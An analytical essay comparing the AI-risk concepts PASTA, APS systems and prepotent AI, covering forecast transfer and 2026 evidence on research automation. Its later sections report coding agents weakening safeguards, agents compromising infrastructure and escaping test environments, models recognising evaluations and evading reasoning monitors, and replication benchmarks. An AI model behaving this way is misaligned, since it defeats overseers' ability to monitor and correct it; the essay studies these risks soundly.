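PASTA is worth watching for only if it arrives before AI has changed the world in other ways. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenged that order of events in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They agree that a technology that fully automated research and development (R&D), and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work.

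Part of their argument rests on US labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, roughly a fifth, to public and private R&D, about half to giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to things like better management and learning on the job. They also estimate that a 1% increase in labour across the economy raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D.

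These figures weaken Karnofsky's argument less than they seem to. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so increasing research labour by 1% costs about a twentieth as much as increasing all labour by 1%. If it raises output by a fifth as much, then an extra dollar spent on research labour raises output about four times as much as a dollar spent on labour in general. This calculation is rough because research also needs equipment, but it suggests that if AI workers were scarce at first, society would gain most by using them for research. Companies might not use them this way because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of a company's research goes to others.

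Erdil and Barnett's argument about abilities is a more serious challenge to PASTA. Most research jobs involve much more than the abstract reasoning that AI is good at. They went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and will already have displaced workers on a large scale.

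If they are right, PASTA isn't much narrower than AGI, which undermines part of Karnofsky's reason for introducing the term. The field is narrow, but an AI system would need a technician's manual skill and a manager's judgement to do all the work in it. A government that waited for PASTA would then be waiting until AI could do most other things.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research may be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first AI workers were expensive to run. Research also tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. Regulators rarely restrict it, and AI companies know the work well and have records of it to train on. The post adds that research could matter most for national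 power even if ordinary work contributed more to growth, since governments care about chips, cyberattacks and weapons.

A commenter on the same post objected to measuring everything in money, because a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its effect on economic output. That is a fair criticism of the historical argument, but it doesn't affect the argument about abilities. The post's own replies make a good case that AI will automate AI research early and medical laboratories later, but this doesn't defend PASTA as Karnofsky defined it.

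### From all of science to AI research

Cotra had already moved in this direction in 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. In the earlier picture, which is close to PASTA, AI automates science, adding an enormous number of scientists and making technology take off. In the new picture, AI first automates AI research. That speeds up AI progress, which soon produces AI that can automate the rest of science.

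Suppose human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first built AI systems that made AI research ten times faster, they would then need only one more year. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so the transformation would begin at a much lower level of AI ability. Cotra also thought AI could learn to do AI research from short tasks, without first needing to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

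A commenter doubted that the speed-up would be large enough. They thought automated researchers could probably try many small changes to existing methods, but that the useful ones might soon run out. Inventing a fundamentally better way for machines to learn looked to them more like the rest of science. Cotra's example assumes a tenfold speed-up lasting the whole year.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume that ASARA can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total. They then keep the company's computing power for experiments fixed and ask how far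 AI could improve itself through better software alone.

If the hardware is kept fixed, the argument no longer depends on mines, factories and power stations, which avoids most of the delays that troubled Karnofsky. Some delays remain because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If these tests took a tenth of the time and could not go any faster, Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to a factor of 10, however much thinking the AI did. Davidson and Houlden think the explosion would be a significant extra acceleration, but less extreme than some people expect.

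Erdil and Barnett are more sceptical because they think AI research needs both ideas and experiments, and that a shortage of one is hard to make up with more of the other. One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for labour and equipment in US manufacturing is 0.7. They say a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also calls the evidence on computing power mixed.

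The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the process into smaller steps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's judgement and fully automate AI research |
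| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first two are separate because writing code and choosing experiments help in different ways. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but it soon lacks enough computers to run them. Better "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and learning from results, gets more progress out of each experiment. In the group's model, the fastest explosions usually come from improvements in taste alone.

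Even the narrowest milestone has needed several definitions. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used a "superhuman coder", which had to do a company's coding work 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project instead describes an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This standard is slightly lower, and it is based on a choice a company might face instead of a measurement of speed.

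A narrow field is also easier to study. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes breaking an AI researcher's job into detailed tasks and tracking how many of them AI can do, which would give a better estimate of *a*. Doing the same for all of science would take far more work. But even if we knew the share, we still wouldn't know how much faster progress would become. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters considered scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Even in those scenarios, they gave only an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two.

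The narrower terms also imply less about danger than PASTA does. AI that can do all of science can, by definition, do the science behind a bioweapon. The definition of ASARA covers only improving AI, so neither of Karnofsky's dangers follows from it alone. Anyone arguing that ASARA is dangerous has to add that the improved AI will quickly become good at biology or engineering.

Cotra has since proposed a much broader milestone than either, in a January 2026 essay in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A "self-sufficient AI population" is a group of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This includes all the physical work that ASARA leaves out, because Cotra wanted a milestone closely connected to the danger of AI killing everyone, and AI that did so before it was self-sufficient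 would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, but expects a period when nobody can tell whether it exists yet. Robots and AI would do most of the work, a few people would still do scattered tasks, and it would be unclear whether anything would stop without those people.

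## Do the three terms pick out the same systems?

One system could meet all three definitions. Alex, the scientist model in Cotra's scenario, is PASTA because its copies do research, and an APS system because it plans and understands what it could do if it had control. If the copies took over and remade the Earth, and nobody could undo the changes, Alex would also be prepotent.

A system can have some of Alex's features without the rest, so the three terms are less interchangeable than they look in stories like this. The table applies the definitions to five imagined systems. "Undecided" means that the answer depends on something the definition or the system's description leaves open.

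| Imagined system | Prepotent? | APS system? | PASTA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that copies itself very fast but has no general reasoning | Yes, if it spreads faster than people can destroy it | No, because it doesn't plan | No, because it does no research |
| A network of specialised research tools with no objectives of their own | No, while people can stop it and undo its effects | Undecided, because the network might plan even if no single tool does | Yes, if the tools together do all the work |
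| A superhuman political strategist that plans and understands power | No, while people could stop it by agreeing to | Yes | No, because it can't do science |
| An economy of many AI systems that no one can switch off | Undecided, because it may not change the Earth enough | Undecided, because it may have no objectives as a whole | Undecided, because it might run on existing technology |
| A superintelligence that obeys a stop command | No, if the command also stops its effects | Probably, because obedience is irrelevant | Undecided, because it may be unable to do physical work |

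The self-copying machine is the clearest case. Carlsmith says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines) lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. It is slightly doubtful whether the machine is an AI system in Critch and Krueger's sense, because it copies itself by a fixed procedure and so hardly makes decisions.

The research network is harder to classify. Carlsmith allows an agentic planner to consist of parts that don't plan, so the network could be a planner even if none of its tools has objectives. Someone or something has to choose which problems the network works on. If people choose them, a person is arguably still doing part of the research, and the network isn't quite PASTA. If a "manager" AI chooses them, the network as a whole looks more like a planner. Even then, it would be an APS system only if it planned with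 an understanding of power, and its plans might draw only on knowledge of chemistry and laboratory equipment.

The network isn't prepotent just because it is good at science. "Technological autonomy", the first of Critch and Krueger's three routes to prepotence, is a higher standard than PASTA. Even so, they say that an AI that meets it might build prepotent systems only "if so directed by whatever decision process determines its priorities". People in charge of PASTA could therefore use PASTA to create prepotent AI without PASTA itself being prepotent.

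An economy that no one can switch off meets only part of the definition of prepotence. Critch and Krueger point out that the internet has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means. An AI economy could be just as hard to shut down without changing the Earth as much as farming and industry have, though the self-expanding economy in their scenario probably would change it that much eventually. Such an economy is less clearly an APS system. Some of its companies might be APS systems, but a market can reliably produce a result that none of its members planned, and Carlsmith excludes forest fires for a similar reason.

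A working stop command may not be enough to keep the superintelligence from being prepotent. Prepotence depends on whether people can stop a system's effects, and if the superintelligence had released a microbe that went on changing the atmosphere by itself, switching off the machine would not stop the microbe.

A superintelligence that obeys only a dictator isn't prepotent, because a group that included the dictator could stop it if everyone in the group agreed. But everyone else would have lost control of it completely, so the definition leaves out a situation that many people would find about as frightening as the ones it covers.

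### Overlap without containment

Three of these examples suggest that none of the terms covers every system that another covers. The self-copying machine is prepotent but is neither an APS system nor PASTA. The strategist fits only the definition of an APS system, as long as people could still stop it. The research network, if it is under human control, may fit only the definition of PASTA.

The last example is the least certain. Chemistry research also involves winning funding, directing staff and getting permission for experiments. An AI that did all of this might need to understand people and power, and use that understanding to plan. If so, all PASTA would be APS systems. Karnofsky leaves the question open, writing that PASTA systems could have objectives of their own "depending on the details".

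PASTA comes close to implying the first of the three APS properties, advanced capabilities. The systems that make up PASTA might each be no better than an ordinary scientist, while Carlsmith requires performance above the best humans. But he also lets many interacting systems count as one, and a million systems that each match an ordinary scientist and run continuously would together outperform any individual human.

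### The same machine in a different world

Whether something is prepotent depends on how well people can resist it. Suppose a machine copies itself once a day, and people can destroy *D* copies a day. If there are *N* copies today, the number tomorrow is

N′ = 2N − D.

The number of machines shrinks if *N* is below *D* and grows if it is above. Suppose people can destroy a million copies a day and discover the machines when there are 900,000. The number falls to 800,000, 600,000 and then 200,000, and people destroy the rest on the fourth day. If a war has halved the number people can destroy, the same 900,000 machines become 1.3 million and then 2.1 million, and are out of control even though the machine itself is no different.

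Defences can also improve. Carlsmith expects any APS systems to arrive in a world that already has many other kinds of AI, some of which may help to manage the danger. That help could keep an APS system from becoming prepotent, but the system might still count as APS because Carlsmith wanted to measure capabilities against today's world.

Whether an AI counts as PASTA depends partly on institutions. Karnofsky mentions AI that matches human intellect but can't do some key tasks in practice because people don't instinctively trust it. Similarly, if a country requires a human scientist to approve every trial, AI can't do all the work of medical research there. If the country repeals the rule, the same AI might become PASTA. It seems odd that an AI's classification could depend on a rule that only requires a signature.

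### When can a forecast transfer?

The three terms were newly coined and had no existing forecasts, so all three groups used Grace and colleagues' 2017 survey, which asked machine-learning researchers about HLMI. Critch and Krueger made the most modest use of it. They quoted its aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, and noted that respondents from Asia expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. A system could be HLMI without being prepotent, or prepotent without being HLMI, but they concluded only that it would be prudent to start some safety research immediately.

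Carlsmith and Karnofsky wanted dates. A date transfers cleanly only when one definition implies the other. If every system of kind A is also of kind B, then for any year *t*,

P(B by t) ≥ P(A by t).

The more demanding kind of AI can then be no more likely than the less demanding kind, so a forecast for one sets only a minimum or maximum for the other. The gap between the two probabilities can be large. The superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but an 80% chance of APS systems, so using their AGI figure to estimate the chance of APS systems would have given half their actual forecast.

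A valid maximum for the probability of PASTA can still be of little use. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert gave even odds that, by 2030, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. PASTA would have to be able to do such tasks, so that forecast implies at most an even chance of PASTA by 2030. But once AI can do the tasks, the maximum rises to 100% and no longer limits the probability of PASTA.

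If neither definition implies the other, a forecast of A is only one of three numbers we need:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A).

Suppose there is a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. If the chance that people could build APS systems by then is 70% in a world with transformative AI and 20% in a world without it, the overall chance is 0.455 + 0.07, or about 53%. The overall chance would be 65% only if transformative AI without the ability to build APS systems were as likely as the ability to build APS systems without transformative AI.

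### Carlsmith's 65%

Carlsmith put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 65%, an estimate he didn't spend long on and supported with a few quick data points. Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI by the same year above 65%. Median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were a 54% chance of human–machine intelligence parity by 2040 and a date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. Experts in the 2017 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was framed.

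The HLMI figures transfer best, because Carlsmith's premise is only that APS systems become possible and affordable to build. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do AI research, so they could presumably build a system that plans and understands power if anyone wanted one. The probability of HLMI is therefore close to a minimum for the probability of the premise. The survey's much lower figures for the full automation of labour by 2066, 3% or 10%, are also only minimums, so they are no evidence against Carlsmith's 65%.

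Transformative AI corresponds less closely to APS systems. In Cotra's model, it means AI that would raise the growth of the world economy to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. A network of specialised tools might cause that growth without planning or understanding power. Carlsmith notes that some tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning.

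His estimate is about the same as Cotra's, which suggests that he used her forecast as a rough guide and not as a minimum. If transformative AI guaranteed that APS systems were feasible, and weaker systems could also qualify, his estimate should have been higher than hers unless he distrusted her model.

### Karnofsky's dates for PASTA

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, reasoned that HLMI would qualify as PASTA, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the tasks that advance science. He read the 2017 survey as giving HLMI about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Influenced more by Cotra's model than by the survey, he put the chance of AI similar enough to PASTA to be transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

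Karnofsky noted in *AI Timelines* that the forecasts he relied on all concern something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should underestimate its probability. He said he didn't consider this a major issue, and his dates hardly account for it. Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, asked him to justify treating the issue as minor, because PASTA might arrive materially sooner than what the forecasts describe.

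Simon and Vasco also checked whether each forecast concerned something at least as capable as PASTA. They agreed that HLMI implies PASTA, but warned that PASTA could be more capable than AGI as Metaculus defines it. A report by Tom Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and they thought this would bring PASTA too. That is doubtful, because research also includes physical tasks, such as preparing a tissue sample. The growth-based definition in Cotra's model doesn't guarantee PASTA either, since AI could raise growth by taking over ordinary jobs while people kept doing the research.

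Even HLMI does not guarantee PASTA. The survey's definition of HLMI, given in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, excludes any part of a task where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. It also concerns feasibility, not adoption. So a country that still required human scientists to approve every trial could have HLMI but not PASTA.

### What did the respondents have in mind?

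A valid inference from a definition is useful only if the people surveyed answered the question as worded. Karnofsky later conceded that they might have been imagining something slightly weaker than the wording implied. If they were thinking of machines that can do 99% of tasks, their forecasts aren't a minimum for PASTA, which also needs the remaining 1%.

There is good evidence that the researchers in the 2017 survey weren't reasoning from the wording of the questions. Their median date was about 2061 for HLMI, but about 2104 for machines that could automate AI research. PASTA has to include AI research, so it can't arrive before machines can do it. The HLMI answers therefore imply at least an even chance of PASTA by 2061, while the AI research answers imply less than an even chance by then. Both inferences are sound, so the answers must be inconsistent. Karnofsky took this as a sign that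 the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions, but he still described the survey as consistent with his own forecast, even though the answers about AI research, which is much closer to what PASTA does, are not consistent with it.

The 2023 round had a similar problem. *Thousands of AI Authors* suggests several reasons why respondents put the full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI. One is that they may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. In that case, the HLMI date of 2047 is for something like very capable software, which could not run a laboratory. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could fully automate, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. If research is among the last work to be automated, the date for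 full automation, 2116, may be a better guide to when these respondents expected PASTA.

Another possible reason is that some respondents took full automation to require adoption, despite instructions not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the full automation forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave answers that averaged 17 years away. For those asked for probabilities at fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years. Both groups had the same definition, so someone borrowing the forecast for PASTA would get a wait twice as long from the second group as from the first.

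More recent forecasts can also be hard to compare, because the same label can have a different definition. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median forecast of 2030 for HLMI, but it uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Compared with 2047, this looks like a 17-year drop in a few years. Some of the drop may be real, but some may come from leaving out physical work, and a forecast that leaves it out no longer gives a minimum for PASTA.

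None of these forecasts gives a minimum probability for prepotent AI, because none of them covers how well people could resist it. Forecasts of transformative AI do give a maximum, since all prepotent AI is transformative.

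## Do today's AI systems meet the three definitions?

As of early December 2026, no AI system is PASTA or prepotent. Some may already be APS systems, but that is much harder to establish because it depends on how a system chooses its actions as well as what it can do.

### How much research can AI do alone?

Most of the 2026 evidence on PASTA comes from one field, AI research, because AI companies can study their own staff. PASTA would have to cover every science, so evidence that today's systems can't do all of AI research is enough to rule it out for now.

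In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often its coding agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

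| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed between March and October, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, and understate it if they have started handing over harder tasks.

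The results also look weaker for a whole project than for a single task. Suppose a project consists of five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each one unaided. It will finish the project unaided only about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). In practice, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

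In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Its model Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy.

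Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. By Anthropic's own measure, it was fully autonomous in none of the work, whereas PASTA would have to be fully autonomous in essentially every task. The 26% figure is also only as reliable as Claude's assessment of its own role.

Both companies were measuring everyday research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested more open-ended work by asking models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when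 nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

However, AI systems' judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the project, but a lot of research consists of such steps.

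### Faster research without full automation

AI can speed up research considerably without being PASTA. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

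Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the central estimate of 2 times the old pace, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times without the extra help from AI, so AI multiplied its pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

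Two other pieces of evidence suggest a similar figure. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents also multiply output by about 1.7. The close match is partly luck, since the question was hypothetical and people are bad at estimating such things.

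A speed-up of 1.7 is far from full automation. Under the bottleneck formula, AI could produce that speed-up by doing about 40% of the work instantly and none of the rest. The speed-up is also small compared with the amount of work agents now do. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If the agents' work had been as valuable as a researcher's, it would have roughly quadrupled the workforce.

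Newer models help more than older ones. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Random assignment means the difference can't come from better researchers choosing the better model. But most research lacks an easily measured score like a program's running time.

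These figures are relevant to Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI. The loop has started, although people are still part of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Bottlenecks may still appear as automation spreads. OpenAI said in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but it also had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

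### Better than the best humans at something powerful

The first APS property, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, is the easiest to establish. A system can have it without being good at everything, so Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for employees doesn't rule it out.

In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Paul Erdős had posed the conjecture in 1946, and mathematicians had been unable to settle it for decades.

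It is less clear that pure mathematics grants significant power. Proving a theorem about distances between points, for example, does not by itself give anyone control of a country. Mathematical ability is useful in engineering and codebreaking, but it is doubtful that a system that only proved theorems would qualify.

Hacking fits the definition better. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 7 August, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy, and restricted the model to more secure computers. Neither event proves that the AI was better than the best human hackers, because the infrastructure may have had weak points that a competent amateur could find, and the evidence about Astra was preliminary.

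However, Carlsmith measured abilities against the world of 2021, so a hacking system could qualify even if defenders using AI can now stop most of its attacks. The best systems of 2026 probably meet that standard.

### Long tasks and planning

Carlsmith's condition on planning is also easy to meet, since the game-playing program MuZero met it in 2021. The long tasks that general-purpose models complete as agents are the best evidence on whether they now plan too.

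METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the time horizon for software tasks was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

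A time horizon describes how long a task would take a person, so it measures planning only indirectly. A model might finish a 12-hour task quickly because it remembers a standard solution. But many long software tasks are hard to complete from memory. An agent has to divide up the work, run its code, find out why it failed and try something else. We can predict much of this behavior by assuming that the agent chooses its steps to make the program work, which is close to the test Carlsmith proposed.

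OpenAI's finding that agents do little high-level planning is about who decides what to research. An agent that only repairs a fault somebody else found can still plan the repair.

### Understanding power, and using that understanding

Any leading chatbot can answer Carlsmith's two test questions, one about computing power and one about resisting shutdown. Testing whether it uses that knowledge when it plans is much harder.

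Researchers have mostly tested a related ability, whether a model can tell what situation it is in. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked them which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models have advanced a great deal since then. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

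A model can recognise a test without understanding power or planning to gain it. Still, a model that recognises a test has some grasp of its relationship to the people who control it, and it could use the same knowledge to plan how to avoid correction.

Incidents are better evidence of strategic awareness than quizzes because they involve action. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The agents may have done so because they understood that the safeguards limited them, which would show strategic awareness. Or the safeguards may have got in the way of a task, and the agents treated them like any other troublesome software. The incident alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

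Better tests may not settle the matter, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Seizing power in a test is evidence that a model can plan with power in mind, but a model that behaves well may either have no such plans or have recognised the test.

### All three in one system

An APS system must have all three properties, so one model's hacking ability and another's planning ability don't count unless the models work as a single system. On the public evidence, OpenAI's Astra models are plausible candidates. They work as agents on long tasks, may be exceptionally good at hacking, and sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

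A system like this probably meets Carlsmith's definition, read literally. It only has to make plans using a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining power, and an agent that knows this much about computers and companies very likely uses some of that knowledge when it plans how to get past an obstacle.

Carlsmith's purpose suggests a stricter reading, because he wanted planning and awareness robust enough to justify predicting that the system would seek power when power was useful. An agent that removes a safeguard in one task but would never consider it in another doesn't justify that prediction. He doesn't specify how consistently a system has to plan with power in mind, so two people could agree about everything an Astra model has done and still disagree about whether it is an APS system.

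The choice affects his argument because, if APS systems already exist, his Timelines premise is true 44 years before its deadline. Raising that premise from 65% to 100% without changing the others would increase his original estimate of the risk from about 5% to about 8%. But if the systems that now qualify are too weak to disempower anyone, the later premises should become correspondingly less likely, as they should whenever the definition is loosened.

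### Could people still stop it?

No existing AI has changed the Earth anywhere near as much as farming and industry have, so none has met the first condition for prepotence. None appears to meet the second condition either, which is that no group of people could stop the AI even if they all agreed to try.

OpenAI's response to the July incident is a small example of people stopping AI. When the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It did both without anyone else's agreement. Models that anyone can download are harder to recall because thousands of people may have copies, but they would stop if everybody agreed to delete them or turn off the computers they run on.

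OpenAI's figures also show why the condition "if everybody agreed" matters. In the week after the company restricted Astra to more secure computers, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59%, but increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of that drop. If computing power shifted between competing companies in the same way, people might keep the ability to stop AI development without ever using it.

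An AI that could survive outside its developer's control would be harder to stop. According to EconoTimes, California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments. To survive after escaping, a model would also need to obtain a copy of itself, find computers to run on, pay for them, and stay on them while people tried to remove it.

Black and colleagues, of Britain's AI Security Institute, tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (2025). Their 20 groups of tasks covered getting resources, copying a model out of its developer's systems, installing it on new computers, and keeping it running. The best of the five models they tested had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine on only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves,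 but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

Later that year, METR evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could automate AI research or replicate itself outside human control, either of which could lead to an AI takeover. METR judged both risks low, even assuming an aggressive extrapolation of the trend in time horizons over the next six months. That period ended in the first half of 2026, and models have since become much more capable, so neither study is good evidence about the latest models.

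METR made a more recent judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The review was about automated research, not replication, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people could stop such models.

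Even a complete set of replication tests would cover only one route to prepotence. The tests also would not show how quickly people would notice a spreading program or what they would be willing to switch off to stop it.

### What outsiders can check

Today's AI falls so far short of PASTA and prepotence that it clearly meets neither definition. If AI research came close to full automation, AI companies would have most of the evidence, and outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

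METR had unusual access to Anthropic to assess how fast research was going, and was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of data they can't see, and METR wrote that much of that data had several plausible interpretations.

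Evaluators don't always accept a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and found it inadequately supported. One reason was that METR considered a survey of how staff used the models too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR still had doubts about the early warning threshold in the November review, even though it had a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other unpublished data.

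Anthropic plans to permanently embed independent evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would help most in judging whether a system meets the PASTA definition, because evaluators could check work records to see which tasks people still do. Anthropic did much the same for its 26% estimate, but relied on Claude's self-assessment.

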